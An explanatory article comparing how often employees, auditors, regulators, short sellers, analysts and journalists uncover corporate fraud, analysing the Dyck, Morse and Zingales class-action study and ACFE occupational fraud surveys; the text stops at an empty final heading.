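# Who uncovers corporate fraud: employees compared with auditors, regulators and the media

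## What does it mean to uncover a corporate fraud?

Corporate fraud is deception by a company or its managers against investors, customers or the state. The detector of a fraud is the person or organization whose action first leads to its exposure, such as an employee who writes to a regulator or a journalist who publishes a story. A detection share is the percentage of detected frauds in a sample that researchers credit to one kind of detector.

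The two best-known figures on employees can both be right, though they seem hard to reconcile, because the projects behind them looked at different frauds and gave credit by different rules. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied large US companies and credited employees with 17 percent of the frauds revealed by somebody other than management or the board. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026), the latest report on a worldwide survey of investigators, found that tips brought 43 percent of the frauds to light and that more than half of the tips came from employees. The survey counts any report of suspected fraud as a tip, whether it comes from an employee, a customer, a supplier or an unnamed source.

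### Fraud by a company and fraud against it

Companies usually commit fraud by misleading investors or claiming government money they have no right to. One case that Dyck and colleagues collected concerns Ascend Communications, a maker of network equipment. When a competitor announced that it would ship a 56K modem, Ascend almost immediately announced that it would ship one sooner. According to the investors who sued, there were strong signs that Ascend could not do this, including some from the supplier that was supposed to build the modem.

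In occupational fraud, by contrast, a person defrauds their own employer. A purchasing clerk might set up a shell company, send the employer invoices for goods that never arrive, and approve the payments. ACFE classes this as a billing scheme, a type found in 21 percent of its cases, with a median loss of $90,000. Occupational fraud also includes stealing stock or equipment and taking kickbacks from a supplier in return for steering business to it.

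This difference affects what employees can do. When a clerk steals from the company, management wants to know, so a colleague who notices can tell the boss. Among whistleblowers in the ACFE survey who went to a person instead of a hotline, the largest group (32 percent) told their direct supervisor. When the company itself is lying, the supervisor may be involved, and the employee may have to report to someone several levels up or outside the company. A high share of thefts uncovered by employees is therefore weak evidence about how often they uncover fraud by the company itself.

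The two kinds of fraud overlap. An executive who inflates the accounts to collect a bonus cheats both the investors and the employer, and false financial statements figure in 6 percent of the ACFE's cases. But most cases in that survey involve theft or corruption on a much smaller scale, with a median loss of $104,000 per case. The median case in Dyck and colleagues' sample ended in fines and settlements of $34 million. Losses and penalties aren't directly comparable, but the two sets of cases are clearly very different.

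### Who might find it, and what they see

Dyck and colleagues draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that information is scattered among many people. Some people notice signs of fraud during their normal work, without extra effort, while others have to search for them.

Employees are the clearest example of people who can discover a fraud without looking for it. Few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, and many of those employees are not accomplices. An engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, for example, encountered the alleged misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. An employee whistleblower is a current or former employee who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Internal auditors are also employees, but the company pays them to check its books and controls.

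External auditors work for a separate accounting firm and check a company's financial statements every year. They see ledgers and contracts that no other outsider sees, though mostly the ones that management shows them. The head of one of the four largest accounting firms described an audit as an attestation "based on information that the company itself provides".

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets for shares and bonds, is further removed from any one company and starts with the filings of thousands. Dyck and colleagues liken its task to looking for a needle in a haystack. Industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration are better placed to find fraud than one might expect. They demand documents for reasons unrelated to accounting, and these occasionally reveal a securities fraud, as happened at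 the drug maker Schein Pharmaceutical.

Of the SEC, external auditors and industry regulators, only the SEC has the job of discovering corporate financial fraud, according to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early version of the study. External auditors must disclose a fraud when they find one but have no duty to search for it, and industry regulators are not responsible for financial fraud.

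Financial analysts follow a handful of companies closely and advise investors on them. Dyck and colleagues give two accounts of how easily analysts notice fraud. They group analysts with employees, as people who gather relevant facts in their normal work, but also describe them digging through financial reports and industry trends to find a misstatement. Short sellers, investors who profit when a company's share price falls, dig through the same reports with more money at stake and have good reasons to stay anonymous. Journalists know any one company less well than an analyst does, but they have readers, and a scoop can make a journalist's career.

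Management and the board see a company's numbers before anyone else, but they may also have invented those numbers. Dyck and colleagues found that managers and directors who reveal a fraud usually do so when management changes or a financial crisis forces a restructuring. Customers, suppliers, competitors, shareholders and law firms also detect frauds, and each sees a small part of the business.

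### Three US laws

Three laws bear on whether an employee who has seen something will report it.

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money from the US government liable for penalties and three times the damage. It also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in a qui tam suit, and keep part of the money recovered, typically 15 to 30 percent according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, brought such a suit in 2019, alleging that Florida Medical Associates and related firms had submitted false claims concerning patients in Medicare Advantage, a branch of the federal health insurance scheme for older people, according to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act* (2026). In her case, a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional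 objection to qui tam suits on September 1, 2026 and sent the others back to the lower court. Similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, requires listed companies to give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. It protects those who come forward from dismissal but offers them no financial reward.

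The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to pay 10 to 30 percent of the monetary sanctions to people who volunteer original information, if that information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

### Four choices behind a detection share

A detection share depends on which frauds are counted. Dyck and colleagues started from securities class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of all investors who lost money through a company's alleged deception. They included suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, except those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest occupational fraud he or she had investigated, provided the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed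 the fraud. The first sample therefore covers only frauds that led shareholders to sue, the second covers only frauds that an examiner investigated, and both omit frauds that nobody ever finds. Neither sample is limited to frauds proven in court. Almost all the companies in the class actions settled without admitting wrongdoing, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their cases, strictly speaking, alleged frauds.

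How often the company itself is the source of information about a corporate fraud depends heavily on the sample. It was the source in 32 percent of the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied. They report 49 to 58 percent for samples of companies that had restated their accounts, and 71 percent for a sample of SEC enforcement cases, which leaves at most 29 percent for all other sources. They attribute part of the gap to company size, since large companies attract more outside scrutiny.

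The share of frauds credited to employees also depends on how a study separates insiders from outsiders. Dyck and colleagues call detection external when anyone other than management or the board reveals the fraud, so employees count as external. Employees account for 26 of the 152 externally detected frauds, or 17 percent, but only 12 percent of all 216 frauds in the sample. The line between employees and managers is also unclear, since the study's list of employee whistleblowers includes the new chief executive of the company ICG, who resigned after a few months and forced it to disclose its misdeeds. ACFE lists internal audit and management review separately from tips, although most of the people who do this work are also employees.

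When several people help uncover a fraud, researchers must decide who gets credit. Dyck and colleagues looked for "the initial force that starts the landslide" and credited one detector per case. For Enron they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press made famous as the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already becoming public when she became involved. The rule is defensible, but it gives no credit to a person whose documents turn a suspicion into a case. ACFE's survey assigns each fraud one method of detection but allows a tip to have more than one source, so the sources' shares add up to 110 percent.

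Finally, the results depend on whether cases are weighted by size. A plain count gives a $4 million settlement the same weight as a $4 billion one. A value-weighted share counts each case in proportion to the fines and settlements it led to, so it measures who uncovers the bulk of the damage. But a few very large cases can dominate the result. According to *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) by TAF, an American group that supports whistleblowers, the government's record $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments includes a single verdict of $1.6 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, which is still on appeal. Dyck and colleagues had this problem with Enron and Cendant, so they capped the largest cases before weighting.

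### Ten invented cases

Suppose that ten companies have each committed one fraud, and that everyone agrees on what happened.

| Case | Who acted first | What an employee did | Fines and settlements ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Wrote to the SEC | 10 |
| 2 | Employee | Filed a qui tam suit | 20 |
| 3 | Journalist | Later supplied internal documents | 200 |
| 4 | External auditor | Later explained the false entries | 20 |
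| 5 | Short seller | Nothing | 30 |
| 6 | Analyst | Nothing | 20 |
| 7 | Industry regulator | Later told inspectors where to look | 30 |
| 8 | SEC | Nothing | 20 |
| 9 | Board | Nothing | 30 |
| 10 | Management | Nothing | 20 |

If credit goes only to whoever acted first, employees have two cases out of ten, or 20 percent. If it goes to everyone who contributed, they have cases 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which makes 50 percent. No employee did anything more or less in the second count than in the first. (The shares of all the detectors now add up to 130 percent, the same effect as in ACFE's list of tip sources.)

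The same table shows how the other choices change the employees' share. If we again credit only the first mover but exclude cases 9 and 10, where the board and management came forward, employees have two of eight cases, or 25 percent. If we keep all ten cases but weight them by money, the employees' two small cases account for $30 million of $400 million, or 7.5 percent. If we also credit every contributor, the journalist's big case counts for the employees too, and their share rises to 70 percent.

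## Who exposed the large US frauds of 1996 to 2004?

No single kind of detector exposed most of these frauds. Among those that management or the board did not reveal, employees acted first in about one case in six, and short sellers, financial analysts, journalists and industry regulators each accounted for nearly as many. This is the main result of a 2010 study by Dyck and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*, and it depends on which lawsuits they counted as frauds and how they decided who had acted first.

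### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 alleged frauds

The cases came from a Stanford University database of securities class actions. The law firms that bring these suits have automated the process of looking for a reason to sue when a share price falls sharply. News of a serious fraud usually lowers the share price, so few large frauds at listed companies should escape a suit. Frauds that never hurt shareholders can escape, such as when a company cheats its customers but its share price doesn't fall.

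Law firms that sue after every fall in a share price also sue honest companies. Dyck and colleagues worried more about including these weak suits than about missing frauds, so they removed suits from their sample in steps.

| Rule | Suits left |
|---|---|
| All securities class actions in the database, 1996 to 2004 | 2,171 |
| US companies with at least $750 million in assets | 501 |
| No dismissal, no settlement below $3 million, management accused of the deception | 230 |
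| Management could have known the truth when it spoke | 216 |

The sample starts in 1996 because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 had just made speculative suits harder to bring. Under the Act, investors' lawyers need some evidence before they can demand a company's internal documents.

Limiting the study to large US companies removed more than three quarters of the suits. Large companies have enough money and insurance to make a suit worth bringing, and suits against foreign companies raise questions about which country's courts should hear them. Dyck and colleagues measured assets in the year before the alleged deception ended, because a company can shrink quickly once a scandal breaks.

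They then removed suits that courts had dismissed, but kept those that the lawyers had dropped only because the company went bankrupt. The $3 million minimum is meant to exclude suits that companies pay to get rid of. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues cited the legal scholar Joseph Grundfest, who had placed the line between serious and frivolous suits at $1.5 to $2.5 million, roughly what it costs a law firm to bring one. They set their limit a little higher to be safe. They also excluded suits alleging wrongdoing by someone other than management, such as those over how investment banks distributed shares in new listings.

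The last 14 exclusions were a matter of judgment. For example, the cruise line Carnival had suffered fires and breakdowns on its ships, and its share price fell 41 percent in a month. Investors claimed that it had played down the safety problems, and Carnival settled for $3.4 million. Dyck and colleagues removed the case because a company that depends on its reputation would have had reason to settle whether or not the claim was true.

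The remaining cases are big, expensive scandals. If employees are better at exposing small frauds than large ones, the limits on company size and settlement lower the share of cases they exposed, but the study has no small frauds to test this. The sample also has no cases of options backdating, because investors sued over it only after the sample was assembled. In this practice, which academic researchers had drawn attention to, companies pretended to have granted stock options on an earlier and more profitable date.

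The 216 cases remain alleged frauds partly because the two sides settle before a verdict. They settle because the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers doesn't cover management if a court finds the company guilty of securities fraud. Some of the cases may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

The cases in the sample vary widely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) summarized each one in *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”*. The hospital company Columbia/HCA paid $631 million to settle with the government after inflating its bills to Medicare. The sample also includes Amazon, which settled with its shareholders for $27.5 million. The detector listed for Amazon is Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers who warned that the company could run out of money. Calling his warning the exposure of a fraud is a stretch. In 43 percent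 of the cases, the company never had to correct its accounts, and most of these involve withheld bad news or overly optimistic forecasts.

### Deciding who acted first

Dyck and colleagues searched the news archive Factiva for articles on each case published from three months before the alleged deception began until the settlement. The searches returned about 800 articles per case, or some 170,000 in all.

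A law student and at least one of the three authors independently read each case and named who had detected the fraud. When the answer required judgment, all three authors discussed the case until they agreed. A year later, they divided the cases among themselves and coded them again without looking at the first results. They also compiled the most telling news articles into a 70-page document, posted it online, and sent it to other researchers, asking for corrections. This is careful work for hand-coded data, although the 2009 manuscript gives no figure for how often the first two readers agreed.

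Three cases illustrate what counts as detection. Analysts at Credit Suisse First Boston surveyed 77 pharmacies of the drugstore chain CVS and found long waits and a shortage of pharmacists, which CVS had not disclosed to investors. Class action lawyers revealed that the clothing chain Ann Taylor was keeping unsellable stock in secret warehouses. At America West Airlines, maintenance workers filed an unusual number of complaints with a federal safety hotline while their union was negotiating over the use of outside labor. Dyck and colleagues credit the employees, though the complaints were about maintenance rather than the company's statements to shareholders.

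The healthcare company Apria accounts for two cases, both of which involve the same $42 million shareholder settlement. One is credited to the media because *Fortune* magazine reported on the company's chaotic billing system, and the other to an employee because a branch manager told the Justice Department about kickbacks.

Dyck and colleagues used three checks on their choices.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" labels the cases it attributes with the most confidence as having a "smoking gun". A case credited to a journalist got this label only if the article made clear that the journalist had discovered the fraud directly. Of the 152 frauds that outsiders or employees exposed, 112 got the label, and each type of whistleblower accounts for a similar share of the 112 as of the 152.

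Dyck and colleagues also used share prices to check whether they had correctly dated each fraud's exposure. If they had, the price should have fallen then and not earlier. They compared each company's returns with the market's for every day from 15 days before the chosen article to 15 days after it. On average, the shares lost about 20 percent in the two days around the article, with few unusual losses beforehand. Some very large falls raised that average, and the median fall was no more than about 6 percent on any single day. The test supports their dates but can't confirm who detected each fraud, because a price falls just as far whether a reporter found the story alone or received it from someone else.

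The check with the largest effect on the results concerns short sellers, whose wish for anonymity could hide their part in a case. Dyck and colleagues looked at how many shares investors had sold short in the three months before each fraud came out. If the average was more than three standard deviations above its level in the year before, they credited short sellers instead of the original detector. For example, they reassigned the case of the cable company Adelphia from analysts to short sellers. The analysts had publicly pressed the company about what stood behind $2.3 billion of off-balance-sheet debt.

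This rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. Of the 17 additional cases, ten had previously been credited to the company itself, three to analysts, two to the media, and two to clients or competitors. Heavy short selling is good evidence that some investors suspected trouble but weaker evidence that they exposed it, since they may have been reading the same reports as everybody else. Later researchers may adopt this choice without noticing, because *Machine Readable List of Whistleblower Cases* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the data file that accompanies the article, lists the detectors after this adjustment.

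### The shares by number and by money

The table covers the 152 externally detected frauds.

| Detector | Cases before short-selling adjustment | Cases after | Share by count (%) | Share by value (%) | Share of "smoking gun" cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 26 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Analysts | 24 | 21 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Media | 22 | 20 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 |
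| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| Auditors | 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| SEC | 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Clients or competitors | 9 | 7 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Law firms | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Total | 142 | 152 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Employees exposed 26 frauds, as many as auditors and the SEC combined. Commercial banks, investment banks and stock exchanges exposed none.

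The shares by value are based on settlements and fines, including those that auditors and banks had to pay. The mean amount was $198 million, almost six times the median. Dyck and colleagues capped the largest amounts by winsorizing, which here meant lowering those in the top tenth to the level where that tenth begins.

Weighting the frauds by value changes little except the media's share, which rises from 13 to nearly 24 percent. Journalists exposed few frauds, but those were at big and famous companies. Employees' share stays at about 17 percent, so their ranking did not depend on minor cases.

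The percentages come from the October 2009 manuscript. Readers can check them using the appendix published with the journal article, which gives the average capped penalty for each kind of detector. The 20 media cases averaged $145.8 million, for a total of $2,916 million. All 152 cases averaged $81.7 million, for a total of about $12,418 million, so the media's share is 23.5 percent. The same calculation reproduces the other value shares to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

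Dyck and colleagues also describe the typical case that each kind of detector exposed.

| Detector | Median settlements and fines ($ million) | Median company assets ($ billion) | Median length of alleged fraud (years) | Cases with corrected accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 36.3 | 3.5 | 1.40 | 62 |
| Short sellers | 25.0 | 3.2 | 1.22 | 45 |
| Analysts | 37.3 | 4.1 | 0.76 | 43 |
| Media | 145.5 | 11.4 | 1.30 | 60 |
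| Industry regulators and other agencies | 45.0 | 4.6 | 1.19 | 55 |
| Auditors | 16.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 88 |
| SEC | 21.8 | 3.5 | 1.89 | 100 |

Analysts and employees probably exposed different kinds of fraud, which may explain why analysts look faster. An analyst who doubts a new sales forecast ends a deception that began a few months earlier, while an employee may be reporting a billing practice that predates the lawsuit. The fraud durations also come from the investors' lawyers' claims and are capped at three years.

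The last column excludes doubtful frauds, such as Amazon's, by counting only cases with corrected accounts. About 90 external cases remain. Employees exposed about 18 percent of these, much the same as before, while the auditors' share rises to about 16 percent and the analysts' share falls to about 10 percent. The employees' share therefore doesn't depend on a loose definition of fraud, though the analysts' share does to some extent.

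### How firm is the employees' 17 percent?

Writers often forget that whistleblowers' 17 percent share covers only externally detected frauds. For example, Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) applies it to all 216 cases, which would mean 37 cases instead of 26. Whistleblowers' share of all cases is 12 percent, which hardly changes when the cases are weighted by value.

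The number of cases attributed to the company itself is also not entirely settled. Dyck and colleagues counted 74 of 216 (34 percent) before adjusting for short selling and 64 (30 percent) afterwards, but the published appendix gives 32 percent. Employees are credited with 26 cases in the main table and 27 in the part of the manuscript that examines their motives. The 27 include the accounting staff who found $500 million of invented revenue at Cendant while taking over the books of a company it had merged with. The appendix lists the detector for Cendant as "Firm (Employee)". The case could reasonably be counted under either the firm or its employees, and it changes the employees' share by less than a percentage point.

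Chance matters more than these details. With slightly different luck, employees might have exposed 20 cases or 32 instead of 26. The 95 percent confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 12 to 24 percent of the 152 cases for employees and from about 10 to 21 percent for short sellers, so the order of the two is not reliable. Even the gap between employees and auditors, 26 cases to 16, could be luck. If both were equally likely to expose a fraud, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one sample in six. Under the same assumption, a gap at least as wide as the one between employees and the SEC, 26 to 10, would appear in only about one in a hundred.

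These calculations slightly overstate the evidence because they treat each case as a separate event. Two of the cases, Columbia/HCA and the home-care company Olsten, have the same whistleblower, Donald McLendon, an executive whose company had been taken over.

### Why older figures still circulate

In many accounts of the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 19 percent of the frauds, auditors 14 percent and the SEC 6 percent. These figures come from the January 2007 draft and are easier to find than the later ones. The National Bureau of Economic Research still shows the 2007 abstract, which includes all three figures, on its page for the working paper. The journal abstract gives no percentages, so a reader who checks only the abstracts will find only the old figures.

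The final sample shrank from 230 cases in the 2007 draft to 216 in the 2009 draft. The number 230 also appears in the 2009 draft, but as the count before the last 14 exclusions. The employees' share fell by two percentage points and the auditors' by more than three. The combined share of short sellers and shareholders rose from at most 9 percent to almost 18 percent.

According to a summary for general readers of Dyck and colleagues' 2007 draft, people appointed to search for fraud revealed just over 35 percent of the cases. But that figure combines auditors, the SEC and industry regulators, most of whom have no duty to look for financial fraud. In the 2009 data, the same group revealed 46 of 152 cases, or 30 percent. The draft's abstract also applies the 35 percent to the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, while its introduction applies it to the whole sample.

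### Three theories of who should have found them

Dyck and colleagues tested three established views among economists and lawyers about who exposes fraud.

Auditors and the SEC exposed 17 percent of the externally detected large US frauds of 1996 to 2004. On one view, they should have exposed most of them, because the law gives auditors and securities regulators that task.

John Coffee, a law professor, argued in 1986 that lawyers who keep part of any settlement have a strong incentive to sue companies that deceive investors. But law firms exposed only 3 percent of the large frauds from 1996 to 2004, and lawyers mostly needed someone else to find the fraud first. Dyck and colleagues allow that private lawsuits may still punish fraud and make other people's accusations more credible.

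The third view, from finance, is that people with money at risk should watch the company or pay others to do so. Lenders exposed no frauds and shareholders 3 percent, while analysts and auditors, who work on investors' behalf, together exposed 24 percent. Dyck and colleagues say this view accounts for only 38 percent of cases, even on a generous reading that includes short sellers. But in their own table, shareholders, analysts, auditors and short sellers exposed 64 of the 152 frauds, or 42 percent. That is still less than half, but it supports the finance view more than they allow.

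Dyck and colleagues base their alternative on Hayek's point that information is scattered. People who already have the evidence may need only a weak incentive to speak. The paper adds two kinds of gain that don't come from owning shares. One is a direct financial gain, such as a short seller's profit or a whistleblower's part of a qui tam recovery, and the other is a better career.

Dyck and colleagues tested these factors together with a conditional logit, a statistical model of which option is selected from a set. Each fraud had ten possible kinds of detector, one of which exposed it. The researchers classified each kind by characteristics, such as having a career to gain, and estimated how much each characteristic raised or lowered a detector's chance of exposing the fraud. Because the model compares only the ten candidates for the same fraud, it doesn't matter that some frauds are harder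 to find than others.

In the model, a candidate's score is the sum of the coefficients for its labels. Its probability of being the detector is

P = e^(own score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all ten candidates).

| Label | Candidates with the label | Coefficient | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Short sellers, employees in healthcare | 0.95 | +23 points |
| Career benefit | Analysts, auditors, industry regulators, law firms, media, SEC | 0.46 | +11.5 points |
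| No inside access | Everyone except employees and auditors | −0.60 | −15 points |
| Money at risk | Analysts, auditors, shareholders | −0.17 | Not distinguishable from zero |

Payment, career incentives and access to information all have effects in the direction that Dyck and colleagues expected. When the model also includes indicators for a legal mandate and for private litigation, both coefficients are negative, which means that auditors, the SEC and law firms did worse than their other advantages would predict.

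The three reported figures are best read as a ranking of the three influences, because the sizes of the effects are easy to misread. With ten candidates, the average chance of being the detector is 10 percent. A coefficient of 0.95 multiplies the odds by about 2.6, which raises a 10 percent chance to about 22 percent. A gain of 23 points is possible only for a candidate who starts near even odds, such as one who goes from 44 to 67 percent, and none of the ten starts anywhere near that. With all four coefficients in the formula, an employee's chance of being the detector is 24 percent in healthcare, where qui tam rewards are more common, and 11 percent in an ordinary industry, a difference of 13 points. From a starting point of 10 percent, a career benefit adds about 5 points and the lack of inside access takes away about 4.

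The labels also explain only a small part of who exposed which fraud. The model scores 0.03 on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than treating all ten candidates alike and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

The evidence that money helps expose fraud relies on the short sellers. Under the original coding they were credited with only 5 of 142 cases, far below an equal share, which would have made that argument hard to support. It is somewhat reassuring that Dyck and colleagues report similar results for the "smoking gun" cases, in which short sellers play a smaller part. The label for inside access has a different weakness. Dyck and colleagues assigned it after checking where the detectors had got their information, so they based it partly on the outcomes it is supposed to explain.

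When the cases were weighted by value, the effects of payment and careers grew, and the effect of access was no longer distinguishable from zero. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" concludes that the difficulty of finding information is a barrier only in smaller cases and is irrelevant when the stakes are high. That conclusion is too strong, because the coefficient on access shrank only from −0.60 to −0.46, while its margin of error grew by about 70 percent. Inside access may matter nearly as much in the big cases, but the data are too limited to tell.

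These findings cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that these are only about a third of all frauds in normal times. The model also compares kinds of detector rather than individuals. A large company's thousands of employees count as one candidate, as does its single external auditor. Employees as a group can therefore rank first in the table even if almost every employee who knows about a fraud says nothing.

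## What do the surveys of fraud examiners show?

About 24 percent of the frauds in the ACFE's latest worldwide survey came to light through tips from employees. The better-known figure of 43 percent includes tips from all sources.

### How ACFE collects its cases

ACFE trains and certifies fraud examiners, who investigate suspected theft, bribery and false accounting. It ran the latest survey online from July to September 2025 and asked about cases investigated since January 2024. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, covering 143 countries and territories.

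The examiners did not have to name the perpetrator or the organization. That may make them more candid, but it also means readers cannot look up a case and check who found the fraud, as they can with the class actions Dyck and colleagues listed.

ACFE calculates each percentage from the respondents who answered that question, leaving out those who didn't know the answer. The number of cases therefore varies between results. The regional results, for example, cover 2,045 cases.

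### Who brought the frauds to light

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases, 2026 edition (%) |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43 |
| Internal audit | 15 |
| Management review | 13 |
| Document examination | 5 |
| Account reconciliation | 5 |
| By accident | 4 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3 |
| External audit | 2 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2 |
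| Confession | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

In a management review, managers check the accounts, transactions and controls in their own area. In an account reconciliation, someone compares two records that should agree, such as the ledger and the bank statement. External auditors found only 2 percent of the frauds, although they checked the financial statements of 83 percent of the organizations.

Employees were a source of 55 percent of the tips, customers of 21 percent, unnamed sources of 14 percent and suppliers of 11 percent. Banks, competitors, shareholders and others make up the rest. To get the employees' share of all cases, multiply the share of frauds that came to light through tips by the share of tips that came from employees:

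0.43 × 0.55 = 0.24, or about 24 percent.

Some of the people who gave no name were surely employees too. If all of them were, the employees' share would be 0.43 × (0.55 + 0.14), or about 30 percent.

The true figure could also be lower. The percentages for the sources add up to 110, so up to about a tenth of the tips had more than one source. If an employee was one of the sources for each of those tips, 45 percent of tips came from employees alone, or 19 percent of all cases. The plausible range is therefore 19 to 30 percent.

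Many summaries overstate the employees' share because they count all tips as employee tips. The accounting firm Brady Ware, for instance, writes in *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026) that "Employee tips detect 43% of cases", which is nearly twice the correct figure. ACFE (2026) did not make this mistake in its press release, which gave the share of cases detected by tips and the share of tips from employees separately.

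The 24 percent figure is arguably also too low, because it leaves out employees who found a fraud as part of their job. Internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation and the two kinds of monitoring account for another 43 percent of cases. Adding them brings the total to about two thirds. This figure is rough because some organizations hire outside firms for this work.

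### A steady share, with large differences underneath

According to ACFE's 2018 edition, tips uncovered 40 percent of frauds, and the share has hardly changed since. The table also draws on ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and *Occupational Fraud 2024*. The last column is the tip share multiplied by the employees' share of tips.

| Edition | Tips (% of cases) | Internal audit (%) | Management review (%) | Employees' share of tips (%) | Employees' tips (% of cases) |
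|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40 | 15 | 13 | More than 50 | More than 20 |
| 2022 | 42 | 16 | 12 | 55 | 23 |
| 2024 | 43 | 14 | 13 | 52 | 22 |
| 2026 | 43 | 15 | 13 | 55 | 24 |

The results vary little from survey to survey, so chance probably has little effect on them. With about 2,400 cases, sampling error alone would move the share of cases detected by tips by only about two percentage points in either direction. But ACFE surveys the same profession in much the same way every two years, so any bias in who responds would recur in each survey.

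The share of frauds uncovered by tips varies much more between organizations than between editions of the survey. In the 2022 survey, tips uncovered 47 percent of frauds at organizations with a hotline and 31 percent at those without one. ACFE uses "hotline" for any formal reporting channel, including email addresses and web forms. External auditors found 2 percent of frauds where there was a hotline and 7 percent where there wasn't. If an employee reports a colleague's theft in January, it counts as detected by a tip, even if an auditor would have noticed it in March.

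Hotlines probably don't explain the whole difference. ACFE reports that 24 percent of organizations with fewer than 100 employees have a hotline, compared with 85 percent of larger ones. Small organizations also have fewer people who could notice a fraud, and fewer internal auditors. In the 2022 survey, tips uncovered 33 percent of the frauds at small organizations and 44 percent at larger ones.

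The share of cases detected through tips also varies by region. In the 2026 survey, it was 36 percent in the United States and Canada, 38 percent in Western Europe, and 54 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. ACFE doesn't publish the sources of tips by region, but if employees supply 55 percent of tips everywhere, their tips uncover about 20 percent of all cases in the United States and Canada.

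ACFE's data don't support its claim that training employees to recognize fraud made them more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed one. ACFE bases the claim on its finding that 71 percent of employee whistleblowers worked at organizations that offered such training. But 67 percent of all the organizations in the survey offered it, so about 67 percent of the whistleblowers would have come from those organizations even if the training had no effect. Allowing for this, a fraud at an organization with training was about 1.2 times as likely to come to light through an employee's tip as a fraud at one without. ACFE also sells anti-fraud training, which is a reason to be careful with the larger number.

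### Loss and duration

The next table uses the 2024 edition, in which ACFE's chart and statistical table give the same median losses. The last two columns are calculated from that edition's case counts and average losses.

| How the fraud first came to light | Cases | Median loss ($) | Median duration (months) | Share of cases (%) | Share of losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 716 | 155,000 | 12 | 44 | 41 |
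| Internal audit | 238 | 100,000 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Management review | 224 | 125,000 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Document examination | 103 | 133,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Account reconciliation | 90 | 118,000 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| By accident | 83 | 110,000 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| External audit | 52 | 227,000 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Automated monitoring | 46 | 83,000 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 35 | 65,000 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
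| Notification by law enforcement | 30 | 675,000 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Confession | 25 | 121,000 | 21 | 2 | 2 |

Weighting the cases by loss lowers the share uncovered through tips only slightly, from 44 to 41 percent, so tips didn't lead mainly to petty thefts. The share uncovered through notifications by law enforcement rises from 2 to 7 percent, but it is based on only 30 cases, so a few very large ones may account for the increase. ACFE capped the most extreme losses before averaging them, which limits the effect of the largest frauds.

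The typical fraud revealed by a tip had lasted a year, twice as long as one caught by monitoring. ACFE takes such differences as evidence that some methods work better, and in 2026 it suggests that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. This may be partly true, but the detection method and the size of a fraud can also be related for other reasons. Frauds uncovered by the police have usually escaped the company's own checks, so they have had time to grow. External auditors mostly look for errors large enough to matter in the accounts. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the frauds that internal auditors found had cost $17,000 or less, while a quarter of those that external auditors found had cost $53,000 or less.

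The 2026 edition gives two different sets of median losses. For frauds that came to light through law enforcement, the median is $890,000 in a chart and $500,000 in the statistical table. For external audits, the figures are $375,000 and $334,000. They differ because the table covers only 1,044 cases, and ACFE does not explain why it left out the others. The table isn't a random selection from the full sample, since tips make up 33 percent of its cases (341) but 43 percent of the full sample (about 1,000).

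### Which frauds the examiners see

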